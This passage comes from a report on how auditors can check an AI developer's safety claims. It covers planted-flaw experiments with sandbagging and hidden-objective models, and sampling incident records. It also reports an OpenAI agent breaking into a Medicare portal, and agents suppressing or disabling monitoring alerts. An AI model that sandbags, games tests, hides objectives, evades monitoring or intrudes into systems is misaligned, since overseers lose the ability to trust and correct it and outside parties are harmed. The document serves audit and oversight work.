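Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its own scoring system. Three of four teams discovered this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single planted objective. Taylor and colleagues point out that the exercise also included no harmless models to test whether auditors would report flaws that weren't there.

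Taylor's group, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team train five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the input contained a particular password, so the organisers could use the password to prove that these models were able to do better. The other three were harmless, though some behaved oddly.

A second team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly concluded that all three harmless models were sandbagging. They missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrote that they were confident it was "the only model that should be deployed". Their probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, but they didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. They also put a 95 per cent probability on sandbagging by a model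 that was essentially a copy of the harmless one they had received for comparison. The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by assigning at least 90 per cent to each real sandbagger.

The organisers then gave the team 80 more hours and let it train the models. The team identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Its final score was two out of five, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

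The sandbagging model that the team failed to detect underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team had run out of time to train it on one. When the organisers later trained it on a single worked solution to such a challenge, its score rose by 35 percentage points. Training it on other subjects had not helped. Larkmoor's auditor should therefore train the model specifically on intrusion tasks, and leave time to do so.

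One worked solution was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But the same treatment raised one harmless model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Most models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100 per cent, because their opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

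Larkmoor's claim is easier to check than the question those teams faced, because the auditor does not have to decide whether the model sandbagged. If the model learns from one worked example and then breaks into several unfamiliar networks, Larkmoor can't say that it "cannot" do this, whatever caused the earlier failures. Further training is much less useful for checking a claim about how a model tends to behave, because it can change the behaviour that the auditor wants to observe.

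### Automated searches

A blind exercise with people is hard to repeat, because the participants learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted these behaviours when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. An AI judge counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

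With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many passages of plain text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined or altered the models' internals did worse. On the easiest group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on the models that most resisted confessing they lowered it by about 4 points. Amplifying honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

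The agent's lack of skill explains part of this result. One model had learned to write code that passed the given tests without solving the problem. That model's internal patterns pointed to programming problems with specified inputs and outputs, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better agent might learn more from the same access.

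Some flaws were hard to find because they appeared only in narrow circumstances. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely claimed to work there. When the agent had a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

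Every model in this set had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because if Larkmoor's auditor reported ten possible flaws, a buyer would want to know which of them was real.

The newest method is to question a model trained to imitate the suspect one. Prasanna and colleagues recorded the answers that 14 of these suspect models gave to everyday requests, along with the probabilities behind each word. They used these records to train copies of the model from which all 14 had been made. The copies tended to acquire the hidden behaviour but admitted it more readily. When asked directly, the suspect models admitted their behaviour in about 22 per cent of answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for the copies at the stage of training when they admitted it most often. Another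 AI, which did not know what to look for, then read three answers and tried to name the flaw. It named at least the right topic in 78 per cent of attempts with the copies and 38 per cent with the suspect models.

Prasanna and colleagues also checked for false confessions, using a copy of a model with no planted flaw. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy falsely confessed in at most 1.5 per cent of its answers. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5 per cent, mostly because the researchers pressed the model in their prompt to name a goal and it made one up.

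The method worked poorly on a more resistant set of models, where the rate of admissions rose only from 0.3 to 7 per cent. It also worked poorly when the researchers trained a smaller model from a different base. Larkmoor's auditor would therefore need an earlier checkpoint of Larkmoor's own model.

### What more access buys

The table arranges the results by access. The rates come from different flaws and investigators, so a difference between two experiments does not reflect access alone.

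| Access | Experiment | Hidden flaws found | Harmless models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ordinary chat | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Black-box, with control over the format of the text | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% of runs with the best tool | Not measured |
| White-box, examining or altering internals | Sheshadri and colleagues | 46.9% on the easiest models; about 4 points worse than chat on the most resistant | Not measured |
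| Weights, without further training | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Weights, with further training | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Word probabilities and a base model to train | Prasanna and colleagues | Topic named in 78% of attempts, against 38% without the copy | Not measured as such; a copy of a sound model seldom confessed |

White-box access seems less valuable here than the general case for it suggests. Examining a model's internals can look much more effective when the researchers already know where to look. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the pattern linked to a planted objective, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers found the patterns by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor looking for an unknown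 flaw would not have those prompts.

To test Larkmoor's inability claim, the most useful access to ask for is probably permission to train the model on intrusion tasks. Word probabilities and an early checkpoint are also worth requesting, given Prasanna's results, and Larkmoor could provide both without handing over the finished model's weights.

### How much doubt a clean audit leaves

Suppose the auditor initially sees a 10 per cent chance that Larkmoor's model has a hidden flaw. The audit methods catch 70 per cent of such flaws and never flag a sound model. Out of 1,000 models in the same position, 100 would be flawed. Auditors would catch 70 of these and clear the other 30, along with all 900 sound ones. Of the 930 clean reports, 30 would be wrong, or 3.2 per cent.

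If the methods catch only 20 per cent of flaws, auditors would clear 80 flawed models and 900 sound ones. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would then be 80 in 980, or 8.2 per cent, hardly less than the 10 per cent the auditor started with. In general, with a starting probability *p*, a detection rate *d* and no false alarms:

remaining doubt = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the audit, and it is also a matter of judgement.

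| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 20% of flaws | After a clean audit that catches 70% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% |

False alarms make both outcomes less informative. If auditors catch 70 per cent of flawed models but also flag 20 per cent of sound ones, they would flag 70 flawed models and 180 sound ones among the 1,000. A flagged model would have only a 28 per cent chance of being flawed, and a cleared model would still have a 4 per cent chance.

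An audit can even mislead. When the team in Taylor's experiment could train the models, it missed one of the two sandbagging models and cleared only one of the three harmless ones. Five models are too few to establish general rates, but if these rates held, a clean report would raise a 10 per cent probability of a flaw to about 14 per cent.

A second audit reduces the doubt only if it can find what the first one missed. Another auditor who independently caught 70 per cent of the remaining flaws would reduce the 3.2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If both auditors relied on the same kinds of conversation, they would probably miss the same flaws, and the second clean report would add little assurance.

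### Natural flaws

The calculation requires the rate at which auditors detect flaws that arise naturally, and nobody knows that rate. To measure it, researchers need models whose hidden flaws they already know about, so they mostly use flaws they planted. If auditors miss a natural flaw, they find out only if the model later causes trouble.

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow course of training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note can leave clear traces in a small part of the model. A flaw that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be more spread out. A model with a planted flaw may also have no intention to deceive, and may only have learned to give certain answers to certain inputs. *Did you lie?* (2026), which surveys the test models used in this field, concludes that there isn't good enough evidence that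 any of the open-weight ones believes what it appears to be hiding.

Planted flaws may sometimes be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor's group trained its models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about whether to hold back. A model that had to decide this for itself might do so in its written reasoning, where the auditor could read it. Prasanna and colleagues say that no test model yet reliably evades audits through strategy, so researchers have not been able to measure how well audits detect such models, the case that worries them most.

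A better test would use concealment that researchers did not plant. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. The researchers tested a range of techniques on two models, using 90 such questions. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, including giving the model plain text to continue, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. None eliminated the false answers.

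The censored models were also surprisingly good at judging which of their own answers were false, so auditors could try asking a model to check its earlier statements. But Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects to ask about and could compare the answers with an uncensored model's. Larkmoor's auditor would have neither advantage. The Chinese developers had also trained the censorship in on purpose. The experiment is therefore a more realistic test of getting the truth about a known subject than of finding an unknown flaw.

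The available detection rates also depend heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, the agent's average success across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor who quotes a single detection rate for natural flaws is guessing where the rate falls in that range, or whether it falls there at all. It is more honest to calculate the remaining doubt for several detection rates and to state which kinds of planted flaw the methods have caught.

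Larkmoor could train ten copies of its model to sandbag on intrusion tasks and mix them with ten ordinary copies. The auditor would then try to identify the sandbagging copies, using the methods planned for the real audit and without being told which were which. If the auditor caught all ten, the detection rate for that kind of flaw would be at least about 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The ordinary copies would show how often the auditor raised false alarms, provided the original model had no hidden flaw already. The exercise would take extra time before release, and its result would apply only to the kind of sandbagging Larkmoor had planted.

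## Judging evidence that the developer selects

Larkmoor chose the 200 incident records in its safety case and knows what it left out, but the auditor does not. A damaging record might be missing because of an error, such as an engineer filing it in the wrong place. Somebody might have deliberately omitted it, or committed fraud by deleting it, altering it or lying about it. The auditor receives the same 200 records in each case.

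### What a buyer can infer from silence

Economists have long studied sellers who choose what to reveal. Suppose a developer has run one safety test, and the result is equally likely to be any number from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). The buyer pays more for a model it expects to be safer. Everybody knows the result exists. The developer can withhold it but can't fake it, because the buyer can check whatever it receives.

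If every developer stayed silent, the buyer would expect an average result of 0.5, so any developer with a better result would gain by showing it. The buyer would then infer that a silent developer had scored below 0.5, and would expect 0.25. Developers who had scored between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by showing their results, and the buyer's expectation of the rest would fall again. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

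If the argument held for AI, an auditor would need very little power. Suppose Larkmoor's own policy requires an intrusion test before every release, and its safety case does not mention the latest one. The auditor should assume the test went badly. Larkmoor might want to keep the details from attackers, but it could show the auditor the result privately.

In 1985, Ronald Dye considered a developer that might have no result to show. Let *q* be the probability that it has none, and suppose that developers with a result below some threshold *t* withhold it. The silent group then contains honest developers with no result, whose models would score 0.5 on average, and developers with a bad result, whose models average *t*/2. After silence, the buyer expects:

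[*q* × 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *t*]

A developer whose result is exactly at the threshold does equally well by showing it or hiding it, so this expectation must equal *t*. If *q* is 50 per cent, the equation reduces to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers show every result above 0.41 and hide every result below it. About 29 per cent of the silent developers are hiding something, and the buyer can't tell which ones. The silent developers who are hiding nothing also lose, because the buyer values their models at 0.41 instead of 0.5.

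The general solution is *t* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*). If the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has no result, the threshold falls to 0.24. At 1 per cent it is still 0.09, so even slight doubt about whether a test took place lets the developer hide the worst results. An auditor can therefore do a good deal to prevent this just by establishing which tests the developer ran, even before seeing the results.

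Dye's model treats having a result as a matter of chance, but Larkmoor decides which tests to run. If a bad result would hurt it more than having no result, it has a reason not to run the test. It can also run several tests and report only the best result. If it ran four independent tests of the kind described above, the best result would average 0.8, although the average for any single test is 0.5.

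### Sampling the incident records

Suppose that 5 of Larkmoor's 200 records would damage its case, because they describe the model probing networks that it had no reason to touch. The auditor has time to read 20. If Larkmoor chooses the 20, it can leave out all five every time. If the auditor chooses at random, the probability of missing all five is the probability that they all fall among the 180 unread records:

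(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

A random sample of 20 records would miss every damaging one about 59 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss them all 23 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to read 90 to bring that chance below 5 per cent, so with a file this small it makes more sense to read everything.

In a larger file, the right method depends on how common the damaging records are. If Larkmoor had 20,000 records and the same 2.5 per cent were damaging, a random sample of about 120 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If only five were damaging, the auditor would need to read about 9,000 records for the same chance of finding one. Random sampling works well for estimating how often something happens, but to find rare events the auditor should search for signs of trouble, such as connections to outside networks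 or incidents that somebody downgraded from serious.

The auditor could use the developer's knowledge by asking Larkmoor to name its ten most damaging records, then drawing a random sample from the rest. If the sample contained a record worse than those ten, Larkmoor would have to explain the omission. It might have misjudged the record, but the auditor would still have good reason to search further.

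None of this helps if Larkmoor picked its 200 records from a larger file, so the auditor has to draw its own sample from the system that produced the records.

### The assurances behind METR's GPT-5 evaluation

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on information that OpenAI selected. The work lasted three weeks, according to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead them about its abilities, sabotage their work, or spread copies of itself beyond anyone's control. METR also expected these conclusions to hold for some further development.

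METR also asked OpenAI about matters it could not observe for itself. The system card summarises the answers under three assumptions.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | What could follow if the answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model might score badly and write innocent-looking reasoning because of its training |
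| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | The measured abilities matched the growth in computing power used for training; OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's monitoring might miss deception that it would have caught in earlier models |
| OpenAI's own researchers had seen nothing that disagreed with METR's results | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance | The model's real abilities might be well above METR's measurements |

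METR's conclusions depended on these answers because its tests included no rigorous protection against sandbagging. An AI monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the transcripts found that the model sometimes recognised a test and even changed its approach to suit the test. METR thought that a model could fake the results undetected only after a leap in ability, which it considered unlikely partly because of what OpenAI had told it.

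METR based its conclusions on its own measurements as well as OpenAI's assurances. It estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3, an increase in line with the long-term trend. It also found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and was confident that those failures reflected real limits. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers to this "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Without them, METR could still have reported that it measured modest abilities, but with less confidence in the measurements.

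The public cannot see exactly what OpenAI promised. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted some details and specific language about the checklist from its public report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The wording could still matter to a reader, since, for example, a technique that improved the model's performance by a third might not count as a drastic improvement, and an answer about known evidence covers only what its writers knew.

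An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have tested some of the answers. The code that scores the model during training would help show whether OpenAI had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, and a search of internal test results might reveal a better elicitation method. The auditor would have much more trouble checking the statement that no known evidence contradicted METR's results, because that requires finding out what everyone at the company knew. Even an honest answer can be wrong, as METR learned that autumn when Anthropic corrected its first reply about training pressure on its models' reasoning.

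### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia, which runs the site, rated the impact as low.

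Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The table uses Australian dates; it was still June 18 in San Francisco when the agent got in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
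| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. If an auditor had asked OpenAI on July 1 whether its agents had entered any outside system without permission in June, OpenAI could have honestly answered that it knew of no case. Interviewing staff would not have helped, because they had not yet found the incident. The evidence was probably already in OpenAI's logs, but a random sample would almost certainly have missed it. If 100 runs in a billion had broken into outside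 systems, a random sample of a million runs would have missed all of them about 90 per cent of the time.

By September 1 OpenAI knew about the incident, so an honest answer to the same question would have been different. But it had still said nothing publicly about the incident, just as in July, so outsiders could not tell that anything had changed. Dye's model fits this situation closely. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would also have wasted the agency's time. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing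 its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, one week after the break-in and well before OpenAI found it. OpenAI had answered a questionnaire and told METR about some internal incidents. METR took these as a reassuring sign and credited OpenAI with "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". The agent in Australia may have been a different model, and METR could not have known about it. Still, OpenAI could share only incidents that its monitoring had caught. METR recognised this problem in general terms, warning that fewer reported incidents in future could mean that models had learned to evade detection. It said that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation could not settle the matter without deep access to internal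 systems.

### California's allegations

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office says the full scope is unknown because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

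No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents.

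Even if the state's account of the numbers is right, OpenAI may not have deliberately hidden anything. It might have been checking some of the cases before announcing them, or have used a broader definition of lost control for the attorney general than for the public. An auditor could settle this fairly easily with a dated list of all the cases and the definition used to compile it. The state has subpoena powers that no private auditor has, but says it still lacks the answers it wants.

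### Remedies for selective evidence

The table rates six remedies against each of the reasons a damaging record might be missing.

| Remedy | Error | Omission | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples the auditor chooses | Good for common mistakes | Good only if the auditor draws from the original system | Weak; a deleted record cannot turn up in a sample |
| Complete indexes of records | Good; misfiled records are easier to find | Strong | Moderate; a forger has to alter the index as well |
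| Cross-checks against computing logs | Moderate; they can expose miscounted runs | Strong for large tests and training runs | Strong if someone other than the developer holds the logs |
| Protected staff interviews | Good | Good if the auditor chooses whom to ask | Moderate; those involved may lie |
| Whistleblower protection | Weak; people seldom report what nobody has noticed | Good | Strong if several people know |
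| Penalties for false statements | Weak, though they encourage care | Good if they cover knowing omissions | Good as a deterrent; they find nothing themselves |

A complete index lists the number, date and a short description of every record of a certain kind, including those the developer considers irrelevant. If software numbers the records in order as it creates them, a deletion leaves a gap in the numbering. The auditor can pick entries from the index and ask for the records, and can also check whether incidents mentioned elsewhere appear in the index.

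This second check also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from the index. Suppose the auditor searches the messages of Larkmoor's on-call engineers and finds 30 incidents, of which 24 are in the index. The index appears to contain about 80 per cent of all incidents, so if it lists 200, the true total is probably around 250. The estimate assumes that an incident's chance of appearing in the index does not depend on whether engineers wrote about it. But serious incidents are more likely to appear in both places, so the true total may be higher.

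An index based on the developer's monitoring could also miss incidents without any employee removing them, because AI agents may be able to interfere with the monitoring. According to the Associated Press, California said in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The developer should keep the underlying logs where its agents cannot change them.

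Computing logs can help an auditor detect unreported tests because every test uses processor time. Suppose each of Larkmoor's sixty runs used eight chips for four hours, for a total of 1,920 chip-hours. If the data centre's records show 9,600 chip-hours of intrusion testing on that model, the other 7,680 would be enough for another 240 runs. Larkmoor might have used them for debugging or for attempts that crashed, and the logs would not show the results, but the auditor would know to ask about them. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to information about how a company allocates its computing power. A cloud provider's bill would be better evidence than Larkmoor's own spreadsheet, although neither would help much with a small test that took only a few minutes.

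Staff can tell the auditor which records matter. The auditor should choose whom to interview, interview them without a manager present, and speak to enough people that Larkmoor cannot easily trace an answer to one of them. An attestation rule like Apollo's limits what the auditor can publish from interviews alone, so the auditor should also ask everyone which document they would read first in the auditor's place.

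An interview reaches only the people the auditor thinks of asking. Whistleblower protection lets others come forward, which is especially important for fraud because concealment often takes several people. Suppose five employees know that somebody deleted incident records, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent. If better protection raised each employee's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one report would be about 83 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, a developer's promise might not reassure many people on its own. A legal right to approach the auditor, with compensation for anyone punished for using it, would be more convincing.

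Penalties deter concealment only if they are large compared with what the developer gains from it. If Larkmoor expects to earn $50 million from a contract and thinks an omission has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to make concealment unprofitable on average. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

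A penalty for *knowingly* false statements can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, since the developer cannot knowingly hide what it has not found. A buyer who adapts the certification used for cost or pricing data should therefore ask Larkmoor to certify what it searched as well as what it knows. Larkmoor would list the logs it searched, the dates they covered, the search method and the findings, and would update the statement on the day of release. Without that update, a statement that was honest in July would have been false by mid-August in the Medicare incident.

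## Reporting the result and tying it to a release or contract

The people who rely on an audit report will not have seen the work behind it, and a buyer may read it months later, after Larkmoor has changed its service. The auditor therefore has to describe exactly what the conclusion covers. The buyer needs a way to check that Larkmoor is still selling the audited system, and a contract that sets out what happens if it isn't.

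### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report on a safety case needs more detail than those headings suggest.

| Item | Example entry for Larkmoor | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The model cannot carry out a multi-step network intrusion without expert help | Reading a finding about intrusion as a finding about safety in general |
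| System version | The build number, with the instructions, tools, filters and time limits around it | Applying the result to a later update |
| Access | What the auditor saw, and every request that Larkmoor refused | Assuming the auditor saw everything |
| Tests | The number of separate tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the crashes | Counting ten versions of one task as ten results |
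| Unresolved defeaters | The time limit may have been too short | Taking silence to mean that no doubts remain |
| Attestations | Larkmoor states that it knows of no better way to bring out the model's ability | Treating Larkmoor's word as the auditor's finding |
| Redactions | Larkmoor removed two paragraphs for security reasons; the auditor says they would not change the conclusion | Overlooking a gap, or imagining the worst about it |
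| Confidence | The assurance level, and an upper bound on the success rate | Giving a three-week test the weight of a four-month one |
| Expiry | A date, and a list of changes that end the conclusion sooner | Relying on the report after it has lapsed |

Larkmoor should see a draft, because auditors make factual mistakes too. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct such errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The auditor can make such influence easier to check for by listing the changes Larkmoor asked for and noting which were accepted.

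### Two sample conclusions

Suppose two auditors examine the same build of Larkmoor's model. The first has three weeks and black-box access, and might write:

> We tested build 4.1 through a remote connection, with its filters off. We gave it 40 intrusion tasks, with the tools in Annex A and eight hours for each, and it completed none. If the tasks are independent and typical of what customers would attempt, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is 7.2 per cent. We could not tell whether the model performed as well as it could. We did not see Larkmoor's run logs, and we rely on its statement that the 200 incident records are complete. We found nothing that contradicts Larkmoor's claim, but our work is not enough to confirm it. This conclusion lapses after six months, or as soon as Larkmoor makes a change listed in Annex B.

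The second auditor has four months, the run logs, interviews with staff and permission to train the model further:

> Four of Larkmoor's 60 runs crashed, so its evidence is the other 56, in which the model failed. Build 4.1 completed none of our 150 tasks, each with a three-day limit (upper bound on the success rate 2.0 per cent, assuming the tasks are independent and typical). After we trained it on one worked example, it broke into three of nine unfamiliar networks. We therefore reject the claim that the model "cannot" carry out an intrusion. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the model is unlikely to complete one within three days for customers who use the tools in Annex A and cannot train it. Adding a worked example to the request did not help in 30 attempts, but we did not try larger sets of examples, which might help. This conclusion lapses after six months, or as soon as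 Larkmoor makes a change listed in Annex B.

Both auditors reported accurately, but only the second had the access to discover that the claim was too strong. The first was careful to leave that possibility open. It would have overclaimed if it had used any of these sentences:

- "Independent tests confirm that the model cannot break into networks." Forty failures do not show that a model cannot do something, and the auditor did not know whether the model was trying.
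- "Larkmoor's incident records are complete." The auditor has only Larkmoor's word for this.
- "We found no safety problems." The auditor looked for only one kind of problem.
- "Build 4.1 is independently verified." A reader cannot tell what the auditor verified, or how.

Larkmoor's sales staff are more likely than the auditor to write such sentences. The audit contract can prevent this by requiring Larkmoor to quote the conclusion in full whenever it mentions the audit.

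### Matching the deployed system to the audited one

**Version records.** During the audit, the auditor can compute a fingerprint of the model, a short code derived from the file that holds its weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. The computation takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Larkmoor should record similar fingerprints for its instructions, filters and tool settings, since changes to these don't alter the model's fingerprint. An inspector can later compare the files on Larkmoor's servers with the record. A match shows that Larkmoor still has the audited files, but it doesn't prove that those files produced a particular customer's answers.

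A customer can test the service from outside by sending it a fixed set of prompts and statistically comparing the answers with samples that the auditor saved. The same model often answers the same prompt differently, so the customer has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median chance of detecting a change was 77.4 per cent across a range of alterations, such as compressing the model or training it further. They also tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

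The method is cheap enough to run every week, but frequent testing leads to false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a customer who tests weekly has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95^52). The customer should therefore run a second, larger test after an alarm before accusing Larkmoor of a breach. The test can also miss a change that affects few requests. For example, a test of 1,000 random requests would miss a change affecting one request in 10,000 about 90 per cent of the time. Larkmoor could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the audited model, so the customer should vary them and use ordinary accounts. A test through one service cannot detect a fault in another, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations.

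**Secure hardware.** Some processors can measure the software they load and sign a record of it with a key stored in the chip. A customer can check the signature and compare the record with the auditor's fingerprint. Engineers call this remote attestation. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that running a model in the processor's protected mode slowed it by less than 7 per cent for most typical requests, and that the largest models slowed by almost nothing.

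Someone with physical access to a server could forge these records. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret keys from protected servers, which makes forgery possible. The attack requires attaching a device to the server's memory, which an outside hacker could seldom do, but Larkmoor or its cloud provider could. Even a genuine record covers only the machine that signed it, so a customer would need a record with every answer to be sure that no other machine had replied.

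**Cryptographic proofs.** Larkmoor could also prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the model's weights. In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues proposed that developers attach such proofs to their evaluation results so that readers can confirm a score without rerunning the test. The customer does not have to trust any hardware, but proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. If each of Larkmoor's sixty runs called such a model 500 times, and each call needed one 15-minute proof, the proofs would take about 312 days on one machine. Larkmoor could prove a random sample of the calls instead.

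A valid proof would show only that the model gave those answers. The tasks might still be poor, the time limit too short, or the scoring software wrong. For now, a buyer will get most of the benefit from version records and regular statistical tests, and could add secure hardware if it fears Larkmoor might deliberately substitute another model.

### Changes that end the conclusion

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to go out of date, because people keep discovering new ways to prompt and attack models. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who has the authority to stop a release last longest. The paper also cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. If Larkmoor kept that pace, it could release three new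 models while a twelve-month certificate was in force.

Annex B of the sample reports could sort changes by the work they require:

- Larkmoor replaces the weights or trains the model further. The auditor repeats the capability tests and checks for hidden behaviour.
- Larkmoor gives the model new tools, longer memory, more time or wider permissions. The auditor repeats the tests that the change could affect.
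- Larkmoor loosens a filter or opens the service to a new group of customers. The auditor tests the assembled service again.
- A researcher publishes a better elicitation method, or another evaluator gets a similar model to break into a network. The auditor tries the new method on Larkmoor's model.
- A serious incident occurs, or one of Larkmoor's attestations proves false. The auditor withdraws the conclusion until somebody has investigated.

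Larkmoor can correct a spelling mistake on its website without telling anyone. Small changes to the model's instructions are harder to classify, because a developer may make them every day and a few words can alter how a model behaves. The statistical test can show whether the model's answers have changed enough after such an edit to call the auditor back.

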